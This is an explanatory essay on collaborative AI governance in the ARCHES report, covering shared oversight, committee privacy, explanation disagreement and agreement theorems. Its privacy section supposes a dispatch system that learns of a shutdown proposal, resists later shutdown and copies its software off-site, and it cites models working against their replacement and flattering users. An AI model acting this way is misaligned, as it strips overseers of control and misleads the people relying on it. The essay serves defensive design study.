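# Collaborative Governance of a Shared AI System in the ARCHES Report

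## The objective and its place in the ARCHES report

Collaborative governance of AI means that several governments, companies or other groups oversee AI technology together, giving one another information and commitments they can rely on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, made it one of four social goals that technical research might serve. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The report examines how 29 lines of AI research bear on a single outcome, human extinction.

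ARCHES uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI technology from causing human extinction. It focuses on extinction partly because people can agree about it more easily than about most things. Nearly everyone would call a world in which humans cannot survive a bad result, while it is unclear what would count as an AI system "aligned" with all of humanity. The report is concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and that no group of humans could stop once someone had deployed it. Such a system need not be smarter than people in general. It might only copy itself very fast, or be very good at manipulating governments.

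### Delegation to one system or many

Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI as delegation: people want something done and hand the task to one or more AI systems. They sort the cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of systems, always naming the humans first. A stakeholder may be one person, or an institution unified enough that an AI system could model it as one person. (When an institution qualifies is, they say, an open research question.) One of their own sample tasks, the safe and equitable distribution of electricity from power plants, can illustrate the four types, with some invented institutions:

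- Single/single delegation: one utility company hands the dispatch of power across its grid to one AI system.
- Single/multi delegation: the same company runs a separate system for each region, and these systems trade power with one another.
- Multi/single delegation: the company, a neighbouring utility, a consumer body and an energy ministry jointly oversee one system for the whole grid.
- Multi/multi delegation: several utilities each bring their own system to a grid that they share.

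However many people and AI systems are involved, delegation goes well only if the people keep three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do, such as which lines a power grid's system will load in a heat wave. Instruction is the ability to tell it what to do, for instance that hospitals must lose power last. Control is the ability to keep or regain command when comprehension and instruction have failed, by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. Critch and Krueger allow that shutting a system down could also count as an instruction, but it is an odd one, since its purpose is to override all the others. A society may also be unable to switch off some functions. They mention food distribution, and electricity is surely another.

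When ARCHES was written, most research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with single/single delegation. The report looks further because of what it calls the multiplicity thesis. It expects that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will be incentives for others to acquire a share of control or for someone to replicate what the system can do. Stakeholders multiply when outsiders see what the system can achieve and want a part in running it, or when its creators disagree over how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so hadn't settled the question beforehand. Systems multiply when the creators sell copies, or when rival research groups see what is possible and build their own. If the utility's dispatch system did cut outages and costs, the ministry and the neighbouring utility would soon want to be involved.

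Critch and Krueger support the thesis by reasoning about incentives and offer no data. Their argument is plausible, but it is only a reason to expect demand for shared oversight. Outsiders who want a share of control may not get one, and an owner strong enough to refuse them still has a single/single system. Whether anybody meets the demand depends partly on how technically difficult it is to share control.

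The objective comes in early because research and deployment can have opposite effects. Research on single/single delegation should help later research on the harder cases. But if a breakthrough in single/single delegation leads several companies to release systems, each built to serve its own customer, the result is a multi/multi situation that none of the designers planned for. Societies usually learn from premature deployments by living through the consequences, which is impossible if the error kills everyone.

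### What Objective 7.1 asks for

Objective 7.1, "facilitating collaborative governance", is for AI developers and designers of governance techniques to work together to make it "easier for diverse stakeholders to collaborate in the oversight of powerful ...". The techniques should secure the benefits institutions gain from governing some matters jointly, while avoiding joint arrangements that are "unsafe or unnecessarily costly" compared with each institution governing on its own. Critch and Krueger define collaboration in oversight as "the exchange of reliable information and commitments" between stakeholders, who may represent governments, companies or other established groups. Collaborative *governance* is the same exchange within the legal governance of AI technology.

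The definition is usefully narrow. It requires only that the stakeholders give one another reliable information and keep their promises, not that they share values or like each other.

Critch and Krueger give three reasons why institutions might want to govern an AI system together. The first is fair representation, which gives the consumer body a say in who loses power first. The second is pooled knowledge, as when the neighbouring utility knows of a weak transmission line that the first company has missed. The third is that shared concerns carry more weight. None of the grid's four overseers wants a national blackout, so that concern has four advocates, while each private agenda has one. Critch and Krueger base their safety argument on the last two reasons. A committee drawn from different institutions should be less likely to take a grave risk by accident, because it knows more, and less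 likely to take one on purpose, because more of its members care about the interests they share.

They also list four ways in which collaboration can go wrong:

- Fragility: institutions that depend on one another may fail together, so that the bankruptcy of one utility takes the shared system down with it.
- Interference: their operations become entangled and produce errors that nobody expected.
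- Collusion: the partners gain too much power over outsiders. Two utilities that share a dispatch system could also use it to fix prices, and antitrust law exists to stop such things.
- Groupthink: members bend their beliefs towards the prevailing view of the group.

Groupthink weakens the safety argument most, since a committee pools knowledge only if its members know different things and are willing to say so. Critch and Krueger think collaboration could reduce groupthink by bringing each institution into contact with outsiders, or worsen it if the institutions come to see themselves as one large group and all think alike. Critch and Krueger do not try to settle when governance should be collaborative, a question they call daunting and beyond their scope.

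Three further objectives build on this one. Objective 7.2 is to avoid races by sharing control. If only one party can steer a powerful system, each party has an incentive to build its own first and skimp on safety. A system that accepts the beliefs and values of several users as input weakens that incentive. But rivals who share control of a product come close to what antitrust law forbids, so Critch and Krueger expect 7.2 to need some progress on 7.1.

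Objective 7.3 is to reduce idiosyncratic risk-taking, meaning risks that one group would run for the sake of its own agenda. Critch and Krueger say that bringing in a second group makes public safety "doubly represented". As an invented example, suppose a gamble is worth 3 units to Group 1's agenda and nothing to Group 2, and the danger to the public is a loss of 2 units to each group. Group 1, deciding alone, comes out 1 unit ahead and takes the gamble. A committee that adds up both groups' interests finds a gain of 3 and a loss of 4, and declines. If the gamble were worth 3 units to each group, the committee would find a gain of 6 and a loss of 4 and go ahead, as either group would have done alone. Joint governance therefore blocks risks that only one party wants but allows those that all parties want. This fits the objective, which is meant to leave room for "broadly agreeable risks",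 but it also means that a committee gives no protection against an error that all its members share. This example assumes that the members do weigh the danger. Critch and Krueger warn that a larger group may diffuse responsibility, so that everyone leaves the common concern to somebody else.

Objective 7.4 concerns existential safety systems, which are organizational units of people, automated tools or both, whose main purpose is to protect the public from dangers on the scale of extinction. Such a unit might watch for the spread of dangerous manufacturing capabilities, forecast hazardous technology, warn of conflicts between states, or issue shutdown commands to other powerful systems. These powers would be dangerous if misused, and states would press for a part in running the unit. If they could not agree on terms, it might never be built. Progress on Objective 7.1 could make agreement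 easier.

### Which research serves the objective

ARCHES uses "objective" for a social goal and "direction" for a line of technical research, so Objective 7.1 is not one of its 29 numbered research directions. The report cites objectives when explaining why a direction matters. The table lists the directions closest to collaborative governance of a shared system.

| Direction | Place in ARCHES | Objectives that its motivation cites |
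|---|---|---|
| 4. AI-assisted deliberation | Single/single comprehension | None |
| 21. Privacy for operating committees | Multi/single comprehension | None as a goal; borrows the sample scenarios of 7.1 |
| 22. Modeling human committee deliberation | Multi/single instruction | 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4 |
| 23. Moderating human belief disagreements | Multi/single instruction | 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4 |
| 24. Resolving planning disagreements | Multi/single instruction | All four, as a group |
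| 25. Shareable execution control | Multi/single control | 7.2, 7.3 |
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Multi/multi comprehension | 7.1 directly, and through it 7.2, 7.3 and 7.4 |

Two rows look odd. Direction 25 would give each stakeholder some control over the running of the system, which seems an obvious aid to joint oversight, yet Critch and Krueger do not cite 7.1 for it. Their own definition would have allowed them to, since a promise that the other party can enforce by stopping the system is clearly a reliable commitment.

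Direction 4, the use of AI to help people reflect and decide, cites no objective because of the way ARCHES is arranged. Critch and Krueger discuss each direction at the simplest kind of delegation where it is relevant and leave its later uses implicit. They say only that Direction 4 would help Directions 6, 17 and 23, and under Direction 23 they suggest using tools from Direction 4 to automate the moderation of disagreements. Direction 4 therefore contributes to collaborative governance indirectly. Consistent with this, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's digest on the forum LessWrong, notes that the early directions are mostly about building safe AI, while several later ones are about AI tools that help people make good decisions.

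### Whether this needs technical research

All of this assumes that computer scientists have something to contribute. Perhaps diplomats, lawyers and regulators could arrange the sharing of AI systems when it is needed, as they have with other technologies.

Critch and Krueger give two examples in support of this optimistic view. In 1973 scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and fourteen years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned their production. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy, has governed protocols such as TCP/IP by what its members call "rough consensus and running code". For the pessimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and produced one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They also cite the First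 World War, in which generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas. Finally, they ask the reader to imagine that in ten years half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, or pollution and power struggles might outgrow every institution that now restrains them.

None of these cases involves several institutions running one automated system. The flash crash is a multi/multi case, and the Montreal Protocol concerned a class of chemicals that stayed the same during the negotiations. The precedents do bear on speed, since fourteen years from discovery to treaty was quick for diplomacy but would be very slow for software. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right, and they remark that the most useful pessimism is the kind that makes its own predictions false. Their value judgement is that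 it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before a lack of solutions makes the world unstable.

The better evidence on shared oversight in the ARCHES report comes from the study of organizations. High-reliability organizations run very hazardous technical systems at high capacity with very few failures. Researchers have studied two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system, several nuclear power plants, a large California fire department and some electricity providers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), by contrast, Charles Perrow predicted catastrophic failures wherever a hazardous system is both complex and tightly coupled. Critch and Krueger hope someone will one day turn the lessons of reliable organizations into quantitative principles for delegation to AI.

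The analogy is limited because most of these organizations, such as an aircraft carrier under its captain, have one chain of command, so they come close to being single stakeholders in ARCHES's terms. They show that people can oversee dangerous machinery well for decades, but they provide little evidence about overseers who answer to different institutions and may distrust one another.

Later in 2020, Critch argued more directly for technical work in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He starts from "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects, such as pressure for it to be fair or not to lead to human extinction. Lawmakers rarely impose a standard that looks impossible to meet. Companies can call a demand unreasonable, sincerely or not, if the algorithms that would satisfy it are ten years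 away, but this is harder to say in public if the algorithms exist or are a year away. Researchers who start on a solution early therefore make the demand legitimate as well as achievable, provided they do not exaggerate what they have.

Critch also scored ten existing research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, calling the scores "entirely subjective". Of the two multi/single areas, fairness in machine learning got 6 out of 10, and computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn individual views into group decisions, got 7. Preference learning, a staple of single/single alignment, got 1 because Critch thought that companies would pursue it anyway and that it mostly speeds up deployment. The scores don't simply favor areas with many stakeholders, since interpretability, which Critch classed as single/single, got 8, the same as accountability, a multi/multi area.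 He valued interpretability in part because institutions that can see into each other's AI systems will find it easier to cooperate, which is close to the aim of Objective 7.1.

The argument applies only when a lack of technical methods is holding a demand back, which is often not the case. Regulators of medical equipment already require manufacturers to document their development and testing, and can keep a product off the market if the records are poor. A legislature could require the same of AI developers now, without any new algorithms.

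Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed ARCHES in the weekly Alignment Newsletter, liked its division of cases by the number of humans and systems. In a later issue, Shah doubted that problems involving many stakeholders call for much computer science. Shah wrote that humanity has usually resolved such problems through governance and regulation, without relying heavily on technical research, and will probably continue to do so. Shah estimated that, without special efforts by people concerned with the long-term future, there was about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants). Shah thought the risks Critch stressed were about equally important and far more neglected, but less tractable, and was "pretty uncertain" which area to recommend to someone with technical skills.

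Critch's case for priority also rests on a forecast that companies will solve single/single alignment because their products need it. He concludes that scarce effort should go elsewhere. Someone writing "as an author" of ARCHES rejected this forecast in a comment on the newsletter. The commenter disagrees with Critch by name, and ARCHES has two authors, so it must be Krueger. He wrote that economic incentives will not get single/single alignment solved "well-enough, soon enough". Shah agreed and said that this was where the 10% came from. The two disagreed about institutions. Krueger said that institutions are failing on climate change and doubted that they could keep pace with rapid technical progress. Shah granted that climate change counted against the optimistic view, but answered that American institutions still supply water and power, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear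 war. He also said that we should not expect a sudden leap in everyone's intelligence like the one in the thought experiment.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger disagree about how much attention single/single work still needs, and anyone who agrees with Krueger has less reason to move researchers away from it. This weakens the case for prioritizing shared oversight, but not the case for doing some work on it.

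In later statements, Critch still emphasized the role of many actors. In an interview about ARCHES for the Future of Life Institute, he said existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of competition among many AI systems and stakeholders. His later essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes industries automating one after another until they can sustain an economy without people, which then leads to human extinction. A committee with firm control of one shared system would do little to prevent this unless the system were very large or the committee's methods spread. In the Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)*, Critch called the search for the "best" values for AI a philosophical trap, which is consistent with the report's approach of asking stakeholders for commitments rather than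 shared values. Krueger spent six months helping to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*.

Shah's objection is strongest where the obstacle to shared oversight is political. A statute might make a utility company admit a ministry to its control room, which no algorithm will do. The objection is weaker once the ministry has access. The law can give four institutions a vote on how the grid's dispatch system runs, but if none of their engineers can predict what the system will do, they have little basis for voting, and more legislation will not help them.

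## Why several overseers may fail to understand one system

Critch and Krueger expected comprehension to be the easy part of joint oversight. They saw few comprehension problems that arise only with many overseers, because they thought tools that help one person understand an AI system can "easily be scaled" to help several. For example, engineers at the utility company and the ministry can use the same display to see which lines the dispatch system will load in a heat wave.

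ARCHES says little about how committees understand a system because it places transparency and explainability (Direction 1) under single/single delegation and leaves their use by committees implicit. Transparency means methods for inspecting a system's inner workings, and explainability means methods for showing how its decisions depend on its inputs. A committee needs both as much as a lone owner does. Critch and Krueger return to Direction 1 when they discuss shared control because, without these methods, stakeholders who doubt that a system works properly might stop it so often that nobody wants a share in it.

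### The committee's private discussions

The one exception ARCHES names is Direction 21, privacy for operating committees. Members of a committee that oversees a powerful system should be able to discuss the system's performance where it cannot observe them. This is hard if the system is clever enough to break into the meeting or infer what the members said. Unlike a lone overseer, who can keep a suspicion private until he acts on it, a committee has to discuss it first.

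Suppose the consumer body's delegate on the grid committee suspects that the dispatch system is misaligned and should be shut down. She needs her colleagues' votes, so she has to propose a shutdown, and they may reject it. If the system then learns of the failed proposal, it may act to make a later shutdown harder. Speaking up could therefore leave everyone worse off than staying silent. Other members who share her suspicion face the same risk, so a majority might favor a shutdown that nobody proposes. The fear has some basis, because some language models in laboratory tests have worked against their own replacement after reading about it.

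The first defenses are secure computers and secure rooms. Critch and Krueger add that AI developers, unlike cryptographers, get to design their adversary. Developers could use transparency tools to notice when a system is deducing private facts from public ones, and then roll it back to an earlier state. They could also require that the system's behavior not depend on the private deliberations, even if it sees them. Similarly, an employee might accidentally learn which colleague wrote a bad review and still behave as professionally as before.

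The constraint comes from research on fairness, where the task is to stop a decision from depending on something like race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) maximizes utility on the condition that similar people are treated similarly. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), a predictor satisfies "equalized odds" if its predictions are statistically independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that statistics alone cannot always show whether a decision discriminates, because two causal structures can produce the same statistics when only one of them discriminates. Their criteria use causal graphs, in which a protected attribute's influence on a decision may be acceptable if it passes through what they call a resolving variable.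 At Berkeley, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments, and someone who finds that influence acceptable will treat the choice of department as a resolving variable.

For a committee, the resolving variable is the instruction it finally endorses, since the deliberations should influence the system through that instruction and in no other way. Critch and Krueger call the two problems mathematically similar but write no formula. One can be adapted from Kilbertus and colleagues. Let E be the endorsed instruction, L whatever the system sees of the private discussion, and B its behavior. Then for every instruction e and every pair of possible leaks l and l′:

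P(B | do(E = e), do(L = l)) = P(B | do(E = e), do(L = l′))

The "do" means somebody sets the variable directly and changes nothing else. This matters because a storm might cause both an anxious meeting and cautious dispatching, and the two would then be correlated even if the system had no information about the meeting.

In an invented example, the instruction is "carry on as normal". With no leak, the system copies its control software to an outside server on 1% of days. If it reads that a member has proposed a shutdown, it does so on 21% of days. The constraint requires the two figures to be equal, so the system violates it. If the committee formally orders a shutdown, E has changed and the behavior may change too. The constraint protects the discussion but does not make the system safe, because a system that copies its control software on 21% of days whatever it reads would also satisfy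 the formula.

Deleting the leaked message is not always enough either. Suppose the leak L has already shifted the system's stored forecasts X by βL, and the system's behavior is the weighted sum λ₁L + λ₂X. The leak's total influence is (λ₁ + λ₂β)L, which vanishes only if λ₁ = −λ₂β. With β = 2 and λ₂ = 3, the system must give the leak a weight of −6, so it has to retain the leak to cancel its influence. Deletion works only if β is zero, meaning that the leak has not changed the forecasts. This is an argument for rolling the system back where that is possible.

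Telling a system to ignore what it has seen may not work. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested a close analogue, with race and gender in place of private deliberations. They gave two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender either stated or left out. They measured each answer in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes". Stating race and gender moved the answers by 1.34 logits on average for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore these details increased the gap to 2.49 and 4.64, and asking what they would have answered without knowing them increased it to 5.46 and 9.24. Favoritism between groups partly fell, but the answers as a whole moved further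 from the blind ones. Showing the model the answer of a copy that had never seen the details worked much better, and the model usually deferred to that copy.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a loan applicant's gender is a different kind of information from a plot to switch the model off. Still, the result supports building the constraint into the design rather than writing it into the instructions. For instance, a fresh copy could act on the endorsed instruction alone.

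If the constraint works and the system never acts on leaks, the committee may come to believe that there are none. A fault or a saboteur could later disable the constraint, leaving the system free to use the private information it has stored. Critch and Krueger therefore want the constraint used only alongside ordinary security. It is in tension with their Direction 22, under which a system would model the committee's deliberations to serve it better.

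### Outsiders and other people's systems

A shared display does not help stakeholders if the system's owner won't let them see it. Critch and Krueger treat this as a separate problem within multi/multi comprehension. One stakeholder wants to understand a system that another owns, but has few chances to observe it and must respect the owner's privacy. Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, would identify what resources are necessary or sufficient for a research group to build a prepotent system. Regulators could then decide which groups must register and submit to audits, much as American farm rules apply to farms that reach certain levels of production, land area or fuel storage.

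Regulators can leave a group alone if it has less computing power than is necessary for prepotence, but they should inspect every group that has a sufficient amount. To find these thresholds without building dangerous systems, Critch and Krueger suggest measuring how speed, memory and parallel processing help a system win games, then working towards a theory that predicts, without a contest, which of two systems would dominate. They admit that such experiments might produce the tendencies they are meant to detect. They also expect groups to stop just short of any published threshold, and advise regulators to set it with this in mind.

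Direction 26 identifies whose systems outsiders should examine. Like everyone else, an auditor with access to a system needs an explanation of it, and depends on Direction 1 to provide one.

### One decision, several explanations

The claim that comprehension scales assumes that there is one explanation for overseers to share. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used tools that rank the inputs behind a model's decision. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one tool on the same decision, and 21 had often found that the tools disagreed. It bothered them when tools picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order, or disagreed about the direction of an input's effect. For example, one tool might count a bankruptcy towards refusing a loan while another counts it towards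 granting one.

Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists that share three of their top five score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same rank or the same sign. They then compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for a number of defendants. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words. Agreement was sometimes high. On images divided into large patches, for example, the methods LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

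In another study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition. The paper also reports that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve such conflicts, but this figure comes from only 14 people.

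A lone data scientist also faces this problem, so strictly speaking it belongs to single/single comprehension, and Critch and Krueger were right not to list it again. But a lone data scientist can pick a favorite method and continue working. On the grid committee, the company's analyst may use a method that attributes a blackout to line load, while the consumer body's analyst uses one that attributes it to the district's low income. If each trusts the explanation that fits their intuition, both sides will end up with better arguments for what they already thought.

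Some of this conflict is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". Two explanations contradict each other only if they share choices such as the output they explain and the baseline they compare it with. A committee could settle these choices before any dispute begins. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the data into regions where explanations agree better, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. A committee with statistical expertise and enough time could use all of this work.

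A harder result comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm inside a neural network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a given behavior has only one explanation that meets a given standard of proof. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. Among networks of various sizes, none had exactly one interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 in the smallest to 910,000 in the largest. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations.

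Méloux and colleagues stress that these are toy networks, and acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behavior well. Good prediction may be enough for a vote on whether to run the grid's system, but it is less likely to be enough for a repair, because engineers who locate the same function in different parts of the network will want to change different parts.

### One explanation, several readers

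Even a single agreed explanation has to suit people who know different things. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality regulators and auditors require can conflict with the simplicity end users want and the trust managers hope to build. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that non-experts prioritized a simplified model of the whole system, while machine-learning experts studied its pipeline and intermediate outputs.

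Developers are not good at bridging this gap. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, 2025) reports two experiments in which 194 developers designed explanations for a tool that screens patients for diabetic eye disease. In the first, the detail and purpose of the policy they received made little difference, and many developers ignored it. The most common fault across both experiments was framing the explanation for other developers. An energy ministry should expect similar results if it only writes "the system must be explainable" into the committee's charter.

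Language models can write a separate explanation for each audience. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), five academics with a computing background tried to guess whether an explanation of an automated plan was meant for AI experts, experts in the field or non-experts. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction plan. For a farming plan, they recognized 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. These five academics don't represent the public, and their guesses don't show whether the explanations helped the intended readers. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations while playing different readers, and its clarity ratings were lowest when it played an end user. There is little evidence about real mixed groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many inconsistent findings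 may come from differences in what the readers knew, and notes that most studies recruit non-experts.

Tailoring also risks telling each overseer what he or she wants to hear. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models tend to flatter stakeholders, who may then accept explanations that match their existing beliefs. Christian and Mazor measured a similar effect. They wrote up 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dishes, gave the models both sides' full accounts, and changed only which side belonged to the user. Support for a position rose by 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1 when it was the user's own; the smaller figure multiplies the odds by about 11,000. If the company and the consumer body each asked such a model who was right about the blackout, it could side with each of them.

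Critch and Krueger recognized this danger in general terms, writing that explanations should be used to inform people and "never to appease or convince them". A committee can guard against it by asking its questions jointly and not saying who is asking. When Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters and showed the models the resulting verdict, Qwen followed it in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, and the favoritism shrank but did not disappear. The committee members would then at least read the same answer, though with different prior beliefs, and whether discussion can reconcile those beliefs is partly a mathematical question.

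## Mathematical results on disagreement between overseers

Overseers can disagree about the facts or about what they want. Direction 23 in ARCHES is about moderating disagreements about facts, and Direction 24 is about finding plans that people can accept while they still disagree. Critch and Krueger hope that moderation could even stop a race between two AI teams that each expect to win. The teams could first agree on which of them would probably win, then merge and give that team slightly more influence.

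### Agreement through conversation

The theory of factual disagreement starts with a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns Bayesians, people who start with a probability for every possible state of the world (their prior) and update it by the rules of probability as they see evidence. Suppose two honest Bayesians share a prior but have seen different evidence. Suppose also that their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Then the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has seen.

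An invented blackout, with numbers from an example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), shows why the words "and so on" matter. The blackout has four equally likely causes, A to D, and the utility company is to blame for A and D. The company's engineer can tell only whether the cause is one of A and B or one of C and D. The ministry's inspector can tell only whether it is D. The actual cause is A. The engineer puts the chance that the company is to blame at 1/2, and the inspector puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but the figures can still differ because the inspector cannot rule out C, and if the cause were C, the engineer would not know whether the inspector's figure was 1/3 or 1.

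When they talk, the inspector first announces 1/3, from which everyone learns that the cause is not D. The engineer repeats 1/2, which is now informative because an engineer who had narrowed the cause to C or D would know it was C and say 0. The inspector therefore rules out C and moves to 1/2.

Two people's probability estimates must still be close when they have only approximate common knowledge of them. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) restates a result of Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, that replaces common knowledge with a weaker condition. Each person must be sure to at least degree p of the other's estimate, equally sure that the other meets this condition, and so on. Their estimates then differ by at most 1 − p. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements also remain impossible when common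 knowledge is weakened in a different way.

The conversation might still last absurdly long. Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to prove that it would, and proved the opposite. In the simplest procedure, two people take turns announcing their current estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1. Their estimates come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

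1/(δε²)

messages. ARCHES shortens this to 1/ε² bits, which leaves out δ, the permitted chance of failure. For agreement within 0.1 with 90% probability, both ε and δ are 0.1, and the bound is 1,000 messages; the shortened formula would give 100. Each of these messages is a number with as many digits as it needs. Aaronson also has a version with two-bit messages ("high", "medium" or "low"), and its bound has the same form, but the constant in the proof is 3,072, so the guarantee in this case is about three million messages. He made no attempt to get the constant down.

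The proof tracks the average square of the estimates, which can never exceed 1. As long as the chance that the two people are more than ε apart is above δ, every message raises this average by more than δε², so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages. This bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

But overseers can agree without being accurate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a simple example that also applies to the grid. Suppose a line fails if exactly one of two switches is open. The company knows the state of one switch, the neighbouring utility knows the state of the other, and each thinks the unseen switch is as likely open as closed. Both put the chance of failure at 1/2, so they agree at once and stop talking, although together they know whether the line will fail. Overseers who exchange only their preferred action may do even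 worse. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits of communication, even in problems that a better procedure solves with few. A moderator should therefore ask overseers for their evidence as well as their conclusions.

Real committees violate nearly all of these assumptions. Their members are not exact Bayesians, and imitating one takes a great deal of computation: the running time of Aaronson's simulation grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion in the case above. Members may not be candid, since the engineer may have orders from the company's lawyers. They also have self-serving biases; Aaronson cites a study in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. Finally, each member needs to know what the others would know in each possible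 state of the world, as the inspector knew which causes the engineer's instruments could distinguish. A committee can narrow this last gap by documenting who has access to which data. It can do much less about the assumption of a shared prior, which Aaronson thinks is the real difficulty.

### Different starting points

Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, measures how far two people are from sharing a prior. For each person, he takes all the priors that could have led to their present beliefs, then finds the smallest distance between the two sets. If this "prior distance" is d, and the two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by at most d. At d = 0 this is Aumann's theorem. People who started from different priors can still have a prior distance of zero if a single prior could also have produced their present beliefs. More evidence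 can reduce the distance but not increase it.

The theorem limits disagreement but does not guarantee that it will disappear. If the company gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8, the ministry gives it 0.2, and neither has private evidence, their prior distance is 0.6. The theorem then allows a gap of 0.6, so their existing disagreement need not shrink.

Critch and Krueger hoped somebody would turn Hellman's result into a practical procedure. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, went some way towards this by having the parties talk until their beliefs are consistent with a common prior and then apply Aaronson's method. For two parties and one question, the number of messages is at most of the order of

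D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the world. For a grid with 100 lines, each either working or down, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Aaronson's bound had no such term, so it is the price of dropping the shared prior. Nayebi doesn't prove that every procedure must pay it. His lower bound, the amount of communication that no procedure can avoid in the worst case, grows with the number of questions and of pairs of parties but not with D. A much faster method may therefore exist.

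On disagreement among real people, Critch and Krueger cite studies of deliberation among laypeople. Experimenters have since tested AI mediators on human groups. Critch and Krueger warn that a service that pushes harder for agreement than for truth could produce groupthink, and that research on how beliefs change could help someone manipulate people's beliefs.

### Plans for people who still disagree

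If discussion fails, the overseers may still find a plan they all accept. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive finding a plan that meets each director's concerns to some extent when the directors cannot agree on priorities.

John Harsanyi's classical approach gives each stakeholder a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and has the system maximize a weighted sum such as w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. If the stakeholders share the same beliefs, every Pareto optimal plan maximizes a sum of this kind with fixed weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still relies on Harsanyi's theorem to justify weighted sums. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the stakeholders will have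 to bargain over them.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights are wrong when beliefs differ. A Pareto optimal plan must judge each stakeholder's interests by that stakeholder's own beliefs, and must choose at every step the action that maximizes

Σⱼ wⱼ · Pⱼ(observations so far | do(actions so far)) · Eⱼ[Uⱼ].

Here wⱼ is stakeholder j's starting weight, Pⱼ is the probability that j's original beliefs gave to what the system has since observed, and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the utility j would now expect from the action. The product wⱼPⱼ acts as j's current weight, so stakeholders who predicted the observations better gain influence.

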